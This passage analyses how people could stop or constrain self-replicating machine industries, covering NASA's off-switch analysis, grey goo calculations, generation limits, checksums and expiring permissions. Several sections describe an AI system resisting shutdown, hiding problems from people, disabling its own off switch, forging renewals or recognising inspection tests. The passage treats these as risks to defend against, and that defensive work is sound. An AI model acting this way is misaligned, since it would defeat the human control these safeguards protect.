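| Vitamin parts | Stops growth, then repairs | Stored parts, substitutes or other suppliers |
| Transport | Separates mines, factories and customers | Sites that lie next to each other |
| Communications | Stops orders and central direction | Machines that carry on with their last instructions |
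| Money | Stops purchases and rent payments | Things the system makes for itself |
| Force | Removes or wrecks machines | Danger to people nearby, or too many sites |

Cutting the power is usually the best first step. The NASA team pointed out that a factory generates its energy in one place and sends it out along cables, unlike living things, which generate it in every cell. A remote signal could therefore cut the main supply to one factory, a group or all of them, which the team thought would make control comparatively easy. It was less confident about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes, which might be almost physically impossible to control once there were many of them.

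A sudden power cut can itself cause an accident. Metal may solidify in a furnace, and a chemical plant may lose its cooling or ventilation. Whoever cuts the power should know what is inside, but if the plant has been abandoned, its owners may not be available to tell them.

Withholding vitamin parts is a good way to prevent growth but a slow way to end production. In the abandoned research division, a store that rapid growth would use up in weeks could maintain the plant for three years. Even after the store is empty, machinery that wears out at 5 per cent a year takes about 14 years to halve. The 42 tonnes of parts that the growing plant needs each year would fit on two lorries, so inspectors would have more success at the few factories that make them than on the roads. Ore and steel are bulkier and so easier to intercept in transit, though a plant beside its own mine might not need to transport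 ore by road.

Cutting communications could make matters worse, because stop commands would no longer get through. The satellite Galaxy 15 kept transmitting for months after it lost contact with its operator. Freezing a bank account is safer and takes only one order to one bank, but the plant would keep running on whatever it has already bought.

Force is the most reliable way to stop a few fixed factories, which are large and much quicker to destroy than to build. The difficulties are deciding who has the authority to use it, protecting people nearby and reaching sites in other countries. A police officer with a key to the switch room could shut off the power without facing these difficulties, so most cases that people catch early should not require force.

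### NASA's "unpluggability" problem

The NASA team also doubted the common claim that people can always unplug a machine. Its first objection was practical, and it asked whether people could unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. A society that depends on a machine may be unable to switch it off without doing itself great harm. According to the team, reversing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people. If a machine industry supplied a country's food and medicine, the government might hesitate for months before ordering a shutdown, even if engineers could carry it out in a minute.

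The team then asked whether engineers could build an off switch that an outside agency could always use and the machine could never bypass by reprogramming or rebuilding itself. It found no proof either way. Rules fixed in hardware seemed insufficient, because a machine that can repair itself may understand and alter its own wiring. Leaving the switch out of the machine's stored description of itself might not hide it, since Laing had shown that a machine could in principle copy itself by inspecting its own structure.

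The team therefore turned the question round and asked how simple a machine could be and still discover and disable its own off switch. It concluded that such a machine would need at least four abilities:

1. Forming new concepts.
2. Inspecting itself.
3. Writing its own programs.
4. Changing its own structure or instruments, especially if the switch is in hardware.

A machine that lacked any one of these four probably could not work out how to stop people from switching it off. The team didn't know whether all four together would be enough. In 1980 all of them were a long way off. AI agents now routinely write and revise programs, so programming is no longer much of a barrier. The physical work of rebuilding a plant is still far beyond today's robots. The list concerns switches inside the machine, so it doesn't show that a machine could defeat a switch at a power station that people own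 and guard, although people might still be persuaded not to use it.

A system can be hard to stop without understanding any of this. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* says that a remote factory must resist corrupting signals and commands, both from its own machines and from outside, and should recognise machines that disrupt its work. It adds that the safest response to an unfamiliar machine may be to dismantle it. These features are sensible for a factory on the Moon, but if its owners had disappeared, the factory might reject a genuine stop command as corrupt and dismantle a machine sent to shut it down.

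### The grey goo debate

The best-known argument about runaway replication concerns machines too small to see. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tiny artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He called this "gray goo" to convey that something could outcompete living things without being valuable in any other way. Drexler concluded that certain kinds of accident with such machines must not be allowed to happen.

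In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast microscopic self-replicating machines could consume the living world. Living matter would be useful to them because it supplies both carbon for building and energy. He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. At that speed, a single replicator and its copies could in theory convert all living matter in about two hours. He then considered what would slow this process down.

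Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but someone could cut that to 40 minutes by releasing them from a million evenly spaced points. The designs Freitas looked at also contain far more sulphur than living things do, so waiting for sulphur could make copying up to 41 times slower, though a different design might avoid this.

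Heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, and he calculated how much extra heat the Earth's surface could radiate away at a given temperature. The calculation gives

P = 4πR²εσT⁴ − S

where P is the extra heat, R the Earth's radius, ε a measure of how well its surface radiates, σ a physical constant, T the surface temperature and S the heat from sunlight. A rise of 4°C allows about 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times present human energy use. Freitas concluded that replicators that stayed within this limit would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would heat the planet more and be easier to detect.

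The figure of 20 months looks too long. It implies that the last doubling alone releases about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that consuming all living matter would release only about 10²³ joules. At 10¹⁶ watts, releasing that much energy takes four months. His main point still holds, since everybody would be alarmed if the planet warmed by several degrees in four months. But a defence would have much less time to work.

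Freitas proposes a defence of non-replicating machines that only destroy replicators. He calculates that holding a replicator population steady takes a mass of defenders equal to the mass of replicators multiplied by the time it takes to destroy one and divided by the time it takes to copy one. This matches the earlier removal condition except for a factor of ln 2. He lists three advantages for the defenders: they can be prepared in advance, they don't have to copy themselves while they fight, and destroying a complicated machine takes less effort than building it. He thinks only preparation remains a full advantage once replicators stop copying themselves and start destroying things. To catch an attack early, he proposes satellites that look for hot spots and, eventually, devices that visit every plant, animal and fungal cell about once a year. The cell visits would take about 10²¹ devices,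 with a combined volume of 1,000 cubic metres.

Freitas and Merkle later said that countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for limits on this research, thought a defensive shield of this kind would itself be too dangerous. The NASA team had likewise noted that predator machines would need careful control.

In a May 2000 mailing list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often lacked them, but raised several concerns about his paper. One reply, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that the technology would first produce better jet fighters and large numbers of nuclear weapons, and that humanity would have to survive those before it faced any goo. Even a flawless paper, on this view, would not show that there was a safe path. This is a fair criticism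 of the paper as a guide to policy, though not of its physics.

Drexler later moved away from the scenario. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing". The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented it as an answer to overactive fears. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, but granted that the laws of physics allow runaway ones. Drexler said that year that he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, an article he wrote for Times Higher Education, he called the scenario an "obsolete distraction" from the serious concerns that advanced nanotechnology raises.

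His later argument about what manufacturers need is less reassuring for large machines. A desktop factory can make useful things without copying itself, but an industry meant to double every year has to build more factories.

### Which limits apply to large machines

Large machines are made mostly of metal and need ore and electricity, so they can't use a forest as raw material. They would destroy living things mainly by covering or poisoning their habitats, so the worst case for large machines is much slower than Drexler's.

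Energy limits self-replicating machines at least as much. Freitas dismissed the idea that tiny replicators would consume the Earth's crust, because rock contains almost no usable energy. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock provides less than a millionth of a watt. He also considered replicators that build themselves from rock and run on sunlight. If they covered all the land and worked at 30 per cent efficiency, they would take 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things. Their growth would stop being exponential once they covered the land, because new machines would only shade the old ones. A solar-powered industry would face the same limit, but it would take over enormous areas of farmland and habitat long before reaching it.

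Scarce elements would limit a self-replicating machine industry in the same way, since one missing material can hold up a whole machine. Heat would limit it too, but only late in its growth. The industry would have to use hundreds of times as much energy as humanity does now to produce the heat in Freitas's calculation, and shortages of land or minerals would probably slow it first.

A satellite can see a steelworks, but a runaway one would be hard to identify because the world already has many steelworks and infrared images don't show whether one has an owner. Large machines would spread more slowly than windblown dust because they need roads, ships or building sites.

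### Human labour as a check

At present, the strongest limit on a runaway industry is that it would still need people. Cotra, in a discussion with Lee, argues that AI systems probably could not carry out a plan to kill everyone unless they were self-sufficient. An industry that killed its workers would have no one to repair its machines or supply its fuel, and would eventually run out of chips. Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of when industry might stop needing people differ by decades.

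Human labour also protects people in less extreme cases. Workers can refuse an order or report what they see, and if they all leave, the plant soon stops. This protection exists without anyone having to design a safety system. But it can fail, because workers who are paid on time may not ask who is in charge.

The protection weakens well before the number of workers reaches zero. Suppose each worker independently has a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm about a system that has escaped control. With 1,000 workers, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is about 1 in 23,000. With 100 workers it is 37 per cent, and with ten it is 90 per cent. These figures are illustrative, because real workers influence one another, but they show why the last few hundred jobs matter more than their share of the work suggests.

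A very large workforce would also be hard for any company to pay unnoticed. At $100,000 each, ten million workers would cost $1 trillion a year, whereas a thousand would cost $100 million, which many companies could afford. A government could also protect or question many employees in ordinary workplaces more easily than a few contractors who had never met.

If industry were fully automated, workers could no longer stop production by walking out. People might still rely on the industry for food and power, but it would no longer need their labour. *Applications* judged in 1982 that people were highly unlikely to disappear from industry on Earth in the near term, partly because they might choose to keep some jobs for social or psychological reasons. A society could also keep some jobs for safety, but it would have to pay for labour that its competitors no longer used.

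### Systems that resist

The discussion of removal rates so far assumes that the machines don't respond to being removed. An abandoned plant that follows fixed instructions may be hard to switch off for technical reasons, as Galaxy 15 was, but it doesn't learn from a failed attempt. Engineers can study it, try another method and use what works at the next site. With a doubling time of a year, they would usually have months to do this.

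An AI system directing an industry towards its own goal might treat a shutdown as an obstacle. The NASA team cited an earlier warning that an artificial system might learn to stop people from pulling its plug, just as people learn to defend themselves against one another. In the equation for the race, r would then depend on more than how hard people worked. It could fall as the system adapted, and a method that had worked at ten sites might fail at the eleventh. People could also lose time, because the system would have a reason to keep them from recognising the problem or agreeing on what to do.

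Nobody has seen an AI system defend an industry, so the likelihood and strength of such resistance are open to dispute. Resistance would also slow the industry's growth, because machines that guard a factory are not building another one. Freitas makes this point about replicators that have to copy and defend themselves at the same time. An AI system that still needed chips, electricity or human repairs from outside would be in a weak position, because people could withhold these without having to outwit it.

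The best time to act against such a system would therefore be while it still depended on supplies that people controlled. Taking several measures at once would be better than trying them one at a time, since each failed attempt could give the system information and time. If it were self-sufficient and could make weapons, people would have lost most peaceful ways to stop it, and calculations based on removing two machines a day would be little use.

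## Which safeguards would keep replication under control?

People could try to control a self-replicating system by withholding a part, sending its instructions from outside, limiting the number of generations, or halting any copy that contains an error. They could also confine the machines, keep a command that stops them, or let them run only on permission that expires. Engineers devised most of these safeguards for microscopic machines or lunar factories, and nobody has tried them on a self-replicating industry. Many would fail if the owner disappeared, because they depend on somebody to act.

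### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, and a sister organisation wrote safety rules for molecular machines in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft the rules, print the core text. The first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Under the rules, designers should also discourage evolution, keep copied information free of errors and make replicating systems leave a record of what they build. Suggested built-in safeguards include making replicators depend on broadcast instructions or on a fuel or vitamin that doesn't exist in nature, and programming them with a termination date.

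Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design stops it from surviving mutation or from evolving, and if it neither competes with living things for resources nor uses them as raw material. They would ban all other replicators by law.

These rules suit a microscopic machine in a tank of special chemicals. A fully self-sufficient industry would break the first one because it is meant to copy itself from ore and sunlight. To comply, it would have to keep depending on something people supply.

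The guidelines are also voluntary. The Foresight Institute followed the example of the rules that biologists adopted for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but those rules had more force because the government could withdraw funding from laboratories that ignored them. The institute wanted developers to regulate themselves before others imposed worse controls, and the proposed rewards for complying included cheaper insurance. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, among other things, but the final law asked only for a study of "molecular self-assembly". The guidelines were still a draft three years later, when Jacobstein (2006) published the sixth version as *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

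### Withholding parts and instructions

Designers can deliberately make a self-replicating system unable to finish a copy without supplies from outside. Ellery and Eiben's plan for a lunar factory, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, includes two such dependencies. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so the factory would import salt from Earth. Without salt it couldn't make silicone, clear glass or one type of magnet, or renew the chemicals it uses to extract metals. It would also get tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from a central supply near the lunar south pole. Without these it couldn't make tool steel, most motors or the cathodes in its vacuum tubes. Cutting off either supply would prevent further copying.

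Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that central supply points would become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew. The method also depends on local chemistry, and they note that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars.

Dependence on outside supplies would stop an abandoned factory only if suppliers stopped delivering by default. Each shipment of salt to the Moon takes a deliberate launch, so deliveries would end soon after people lost interest. On Earth, distributors would keep supplying an abandoned division as long as it paid its bills. They could require a named person to approve every order, but this would inconvenience all their ordinary customers too.

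People can withhold instructions in much the same way. In Merkle's broadcast architecture, a central computer sends each step to many simple constructors, which carry it out without storing a plan. Freitas and Merkle say this makes the constructors smaller and simpler, lets people quickly switch them to a new product, and prevents them from working on their own. Similarly, a cell's nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle mention, blocking a single type of messenger reduced production of the corresponding protein by 98 per cent.

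However, any break in the link halts production. The constructors must also be unable to store what they receive, which is harder to guarantee now that a memory card could hold the whole description of NASA's lunar seed. A robot that has learnt to assemble motors already carries part of the plan in its control software. Ellery and Eiben would therefore fix the settings of their machines' neural networks to prevent learning, and let the machines receive messages but not send any to one another. Such machines would be safer, but they would struggle with the many unfamiliar repairs that an industry without people would face.

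Broadcasting also moves the problem of control to the central computer. If the owner disappears and the computer keeps sending instructions, the constructors will keep building. If an AI system runs the computer, the constructors will follow that system's instructions.

### Counting generations

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes limiting replication with a mechanical version of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. Telomeres shorten each time a human cell divides, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell can no longer divide. A self-replicating factory's instructions would sit in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells, one for each generation allowed. Before building a copy, the factory would physically remove one cell from its tail, and the copy would start with an equally short tail. When the tail was gone, neither could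 reproduce. Ellery prefers a physical tail to a software counter because it is more robust.

The parent's tail has to get shorter as well as the copy's. A dividing cell is replaced by its two daughters, but a factory remains after it builds another. If only the copy's tail got shorter, a factory with a tail of length 13 could keep making factories with tails of length 12 forever.

If each machine makes r copies per generation, the population after i generations is

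P = (1 + r)^i

If every machine makes two copies of itself in each generation, 13 generations produce about 1.6 million machines. Somebody has to choose the number of generations in advance, and the machines that exist when the limit takes effect will keep running. If the job turns out to need more generations, people have to attach new tails, and anything that can attach a tail can defeat the limit.

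Making two copies per generation requires a second counter, which Ellery identifies as a weak point. If it malfunctions, the factory can reproduce without limit. He compares this to cancer, and 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus that activates when a factory starts a third copy in the same generation. The virus could set all the connections in the factory's neural networks to zero, but tiny metal whiskers sometimes grow in electronics and might bridge the gaps. Ellery would instead have the virus load settings that make each network output its own settings, leaving it useless for anything else. The virus would need its own way of counting, because it might never activate if it relied on the counter that had failed.

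Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after making a finite number of copies. This doesn't limit the number of generations, because a machine that makes two copies before it breaks still leaves two successors.

### Checking every copy

A limit in the instructions lasts only as long as machines copy it correctly. Engineers can store several copies of the instructions and use the value that most copies have for each bit. They can also add a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, which will almost certainly no longer match if the file changes. Freitas and Merkle describe using the checksum as an activation key, so that construction halts if the number is wrong.

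If each bit has a probability p of being copied wrongly, a majority vote among three stored copies gives the wrong result only when at least two are wrong at the same place, which has a probability of about 3p². With five copies, at least three must be wrong, which has a probability of about 10p³. Ellery and Eiben give one in a million as a typical error rate for spacecraft communications. The table applies that rate to NASA's estimate of 272 billion bits for the lunar seed and assumes that 1,000 of those bits define the generation limit.

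| Stored copies that vote | Chance of error per bit | Average new errors per machine | Expected changes to the limit while making 1.6 million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻⁶ | 272,000 | 1,600 |
| Three | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Five | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000003 | 0.00000002 |

With majority voting among three copies, about 890,000 of the 1.6 million machines would still receive a description containing an error. A 32-bit checksum misses a random change about once in 4.3 billion times, so the chance that it would miss even one of the 890,000 faulty descriptions is about 1 in 5,000.

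Checking takes extra storage, which could be hard to provide on the Moon. Ellery would use magnetic memory because it resists radiation and a lunar factory could make it. At the higher of the densities he gives, 2.5 million bits per cubic metre, one copy of the NASA description would fill about 109,000 cubic metres, or more than 40 Olympic swimming pools. Voting would require three or five copies. More efficient codes need much less storage. One that Ellery and Eiben mention, already common on spacecraft, adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols and can correct up to 16 wrong symbols.

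The calculation assumes that errors are random and independent. If a damaged copying head makes the same mistake in all three stored copies, majority voting will not correct it. A fault could also make a machine skip the check. If that happened to one machine in 10,000, about 160 of the 1.6 million would go unchecked, however long the checksum was. Even a perfect check would preserve any mistake in the original design.

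The Foresight guidelines also recommend encrypting the instructions so that a copying error scrambles them. With many common encryption methods, one wrong bit damages only a small block of the file or a single bit, so designers would need a method that spreads every change through the whole file.

### Could machines evolve past their limits?

To evolve past a limit, a machine would need an error that escaped the checks, left the machine working and passed to its copies. Drexler argues that machines rarely survive random errors. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* (2009) quotes him as saying that to evolve, a system must regularly tolerate significant, uncoordinated changes to its structure, sometimes benefit from them, and remain competitive after each one. Living things often manage this. But if a random error makes one gear too large, the gearbox jams, because the other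 gears are very unlikely to change to match.

In a reply, the Foresight Institute points out that evolution acts on a machine's instructions, not its body. A rigid machine could still evolve if small changes to its instructions tended to produce other designs that worked. Freitas and Merkle recommend writing the instructions as a blueprint, which specifies the parts and where they go, rather than as a recipe, which lists building steps. Changing an early step in a recipe can alter the whole machine at once, which gives evolution more variation to act on. They would also prevent machines from exchanging instructions, because this could combine useful changes, as sex does.

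Drexler's argument works better for new abilities than for lost restraints. A machine may need many parts to change together to gain an ability, but a single broken counter may remove its generation limit and leave it otherwise working as well as before. Based on the table, there would be about 1,600 changes to the limit without checks. Even if most of them had no effect or disabled the machine, one harmful change could be enough. Designers could reduce this risk by making the limit part of something the machine can't work without. For example, the signal that reads the instructions could pass through the tail of blank cells, so that a broken tail would make the instructions unreadable.

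Errors can also spread without changing the instructions. Freitas and Merkle give an example from Phoenix, in which a badly built robot arm tends to build arms with the same defect. A checksum of the instructions would not detect the defect, so somebody would have to measure the machines too.

Ellery and Eiben consider several views of error correction, including that it only slows evolution down. They doubt that people could let machines evolve under supervision, because "partial control is no control". They think partial control may even be worse than none, since it gives people an illusion of control. Their argument seems too strong as a general rule, because slowing a system down gives people more time to stop it. But the argument is a good reason not to rely on a single safeguard.

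### The objection to self-replicating space probes

Space probes that copy themselves at each star they reach would be especially hard to control. The physicist Frank Tipler argued around 1980 that any advanced civilisation would send such probes, that they would have spread across the Galaxy by now, and that their absence suggests we are alone. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence" (1983) that releasing self-replicating machines into the Galaxy would be so irresponsible that no intelligent species would do it. If so, other civilisations could exist and have chosen not to send probes.

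Ellery replies that the machines are too useful to give up, so engineers should make them safe. Controlling the supply of salt from Earth can't restrain a probe at another star. Of the safeguards in his earlier work with Eiben, he thinks only error correction would suit interstellar probes, because each probe carries it and it keeps later copies the same as the first. He now adds a limit on the number of generations. If each machine makes two copies per generation, he calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion machines. This figure counts older machines repeatedly because it adds together the populations at every generation. His formula gives a final population of 282 billion, still about one machine for every star in the Galaxy.

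Error correction addresses the risk that probes would mutate, but it doesn't help if the first probe has a dangerous flaw. Every copy would inherit the flaw exactly, and people would have no practical way to correct it, because a message to a probe 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive. Sagan and Newman's conclusion is also hard to defend, since it depends on every civilisation being careful for ever. They make a stronger practical point when they warn that a civilisation would have to get the design right the first time, without being able to test it over the distances and periods involved.

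### Confinement and the case against free-roaming replicators

Confinement means keeping self-replicating machines on a controlled site and releasing only products that can't replicate. Freitas and Merkle give the example of medical devices made in a factory. Doctors would put only the devices into patients, and the devices would be smaller and simpler without their own copying machinery. The drawback is that confined machines can't work outside, even when they would be most useful there. According to an account that Freitas and Merkle quote, American rules kept genetically engineered oil-eating bacteria in sealed laboratories, which delayed the use of bacteria against pollution for a few years, until scientists improved other bacteria without genetic engineering.

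In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that useful manufacturing never needs free-roaming replicators. Such a machine has to find and process its own raw materials, collect energy, move about and carry all its instructions, none of which improves the product. A fixed factory can receive materials, power and instructions from outside and use all its machinery for production. Factories can still multiply quickly, because people can order one factory to make the parts for the next. Manufacturers would therefore lose nothing if governments banned free-roaming replicators. Drexler made the same case in Times Higher Education, where he called systems that don't replicate themselves simpler and more efficient.

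The argument is convincing for desktop factories that run on purified chemicals. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* goes further and calls self-replication a poor way to judge whether a machine might escape control or be misused. This makes sense, because a factory that can copy itself but has to buy a special feedstock may be easier to stop than one that can't copy itself but runs on sunlight and soil.

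An automated economy would be harder to control, because it could replicate even if every site followed Phoenix and Drexler's advice. Each steelworks or chip plant would stay in one place and buy what it needs, and only the whole network would replicate. The network would use natural resources and spread to new land, which Phoenix and Drexler's factories don't need to do. No engineer would have designed the whole network, so nobody would have had the chance to give it a generation limit. A ban on free-roaming replicators would not apply to any of the firms.

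A self-replicating machine economy could also lose its safeguards without any copying errors. Firms change their designs on purpose, and an engineer or an AI system can redesign every gear in a gearbox at once. Suppose one firm sells robots that need monthly permission to run, and a competitor sells cheaper ones that don't. If customers choose the cheaper robots, the safeguard disappears from the market even though every factory copies its designs perfectly.

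Governments could require every manufacturer to build a safeguard against uncontrolled replication into its machines. Or they could focus on the few firms that make something all the others need, such as advanced chips, and let those firms sell it only for use in machines that have the safeguard. Either approach would need countries to cooperate, since firms could otherwise move production to wherever the rule didn't apply.

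### Why a lack of contact should stop the machines

Freitas and Merkle reproduce some safety rules from BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots. One rule requires that the operator be able to override any autonomous movement by remote control. Another requires power to the wheels and weapons to cut off within one second if the transmitter stops sending. If the transmitter breaks, the operator can't send an override command, but the automatic cutoff would still stop the robot.

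A stop command works only if somebody knows about the problem, has the authority to act, still has the code, can reach the machines and sends a signal they accept. If each of these five conditions independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the command works about 59 per cent of the time. Nobody is monitoring an abandoned plant, so a command has no chance of stopping it, however good the receiver is.

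With an expiring permission, most of the same failures shut the plant down. If the owner has died, forgotten the plant or lost the code, no renewal arrives and the plant stops. Engineers call such a device fail-safe. But it will sometimes stop a plant that people want to keep running. If each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing by accident, a plant with monthly renewals has an 11 per cent chance of at least one needless stop in a year, and a plant with weekly renewals has a 41 per cent chance.

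A longer permission period causes fewer needless stops but gives an abandoned system more time to grow. The table shows how many times larger a system could become between the permission's last renewal and its expiry. The 16-day doubling time is Binder's energy-based limit for a very light solar industry.

| Length of permission | Growth if the system doubles every year | Growth if it doubles every 16 days |
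|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.06 times | 3.7 times |
| 90 days | 1.2 times | 49 times |
| One year | 2 times | 7.4 million times |

An annual permission might therefore be good enough for an industry that uses present-day methods, but useless for a much faster one.

Each permission should cover only a list of named machines, so that a new copy can't start work until a person has approved it. Otherwise, one renewal could authorise a million copies that the owner didn't know about. A countdown that only a renewal can reset would be safer than a calendar date, because a fault could set the plant's clock back. When a permission expires, the plant should stop building new machines, then stop other production, then shut down its furnaces and chemical tanks in a safe order. Stopping in stages would make a needless shutdown less damaging.

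Permissions would be hard to forge if people issued them as digital signatures, which a machine can check but only somebody with a secret key can create. An AI system could still rewrite the program that checks them. A safer place for the check would be a circuit breaker on the power supply, outside the plant and out of the system's reach, provided the plant had no other source of power.

### How the safeguards perform in different failures

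The table assesses each safeguard against the three ways people might lose control. The entries are judgements based on how the safeguards work, since nobody has tested them on a self-replicating industry.

| Safeguard | The owner abandons the system | The copies have a design fault | An AI system resists control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld vitamin parts | Works only if each delivery needs a person's approval | Works, unless the fault removes the need for the part | Works until the system finds a stockpile, substitute or new supplier |
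| Broadcast instructions | Fails if the central computer keeps sending | Works if the machines can't store instructions | Fails if the AI system runs the central computer |
| Generation limit | Stops growth but not production | Fails if the fault is in the counter | Fails if the system can rebuild the counter |
| Error detection | Doesn't help, because the copies are correct | Catches copying errors but not mistakes in the original | Fails if the system can change the check |
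| Physical confinement | Works while the barrier lasts | Works if the barrier doesn't rely on the faulty machines | Weak if the system can buy things or hire people outside |
| Stop command | Fails, because nobody sends it | Fails in any copy with a faulty receiver | Fails if the system can block or ignore it |
| Expiring permission | Works if renewal needs a person | Fails if the fault is in the timer or the check | Fails if the system can forge the renewal or trick someone into granting it |

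No single safeguard is reliable in all three columns. Combining safeguards helps only if they don't share a weakness. If a generation limit, a checksum and an expiring permission all run on the same computer, one fault or one intruder could disable all three. A better combination would be an expiring permission at the power supply, a vitamin part from a supplier that checks with a person, and a generation limit in the hardware.

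### If operators automate the renewal

The most practical objection to expiring permissions is that operators would automate the renewals. A plant manager who has to approve the same form every month, and loses money whenever somebody forgets, will soon ask for a program to do it. The plant would then keep renewing its own permission after everyone had left. The permission would work like a stop command, because somebody would have to find the program and switch it off to halt the plant.

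Website certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is genuine, are a precedent for permissions that expire. For years people renewed many of them by hand. When the non-profit organisation Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates that last 90 days, it chose the short period partly to encourage automatic renewal. This was sensible for websites, where the main danger is that a certificate lapses by mistake. A shorter permission to replicate would limit how far an abandoned system can grow, but the example suggests it would also give operators more reason to automate the renewal.

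Even a device that seems to require a living person can fail. In 2003 a train derailed at Waterfall, near Sydney, after its driver had a heart attack, and seven people died. The train had a pedal that was supposed to apply the brakes if he stopped pressing it, but the weight of his legs held it down. Many trains now have a device that makes the driver respond at intervals, which is harder to satisfy by accident but doesn't prove that the driver is watching the track.

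An outside insurer or inspector could be responsible for renewing the plant's permission to replicate. They could visit the plant, count the machines and compare the total with the plant's records. The operator couldn't automate this alone, and an insurer liable for any damage would have a reason to do it properly. But inspections cost money, so the insurer would be tempted to replace visits with a data feed from the plant. An abandoned division could also go on paying for inspections, so the inspector would have to confirm that somebody was in charge as well as check that the machines were in good order.

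The permission could also be tied to a physical object. A plant might need a cartridge that wears out after three months and that only one supplier makes. Software could order a replacement for this vitamin part but couldn't make one, so the supplier could regularly ask who was responsible for the plant. The safeguard would fail if the supplier also automated its sales.

Inspectors could also test whether anyone reads the renewal requests by occasionally sending the operator one that a careful person would refuse, such as a request that lists twice as many machines as the plant is supposed to have. If the operator approved it, inspectors would know that renewals had become automatic or careless. The test request wouldn't authorise anything, so approving it would do no harm. An AI system might learn to recognise the tests and refuse only those, but an abandoned program that approves everything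 would fail the first one.
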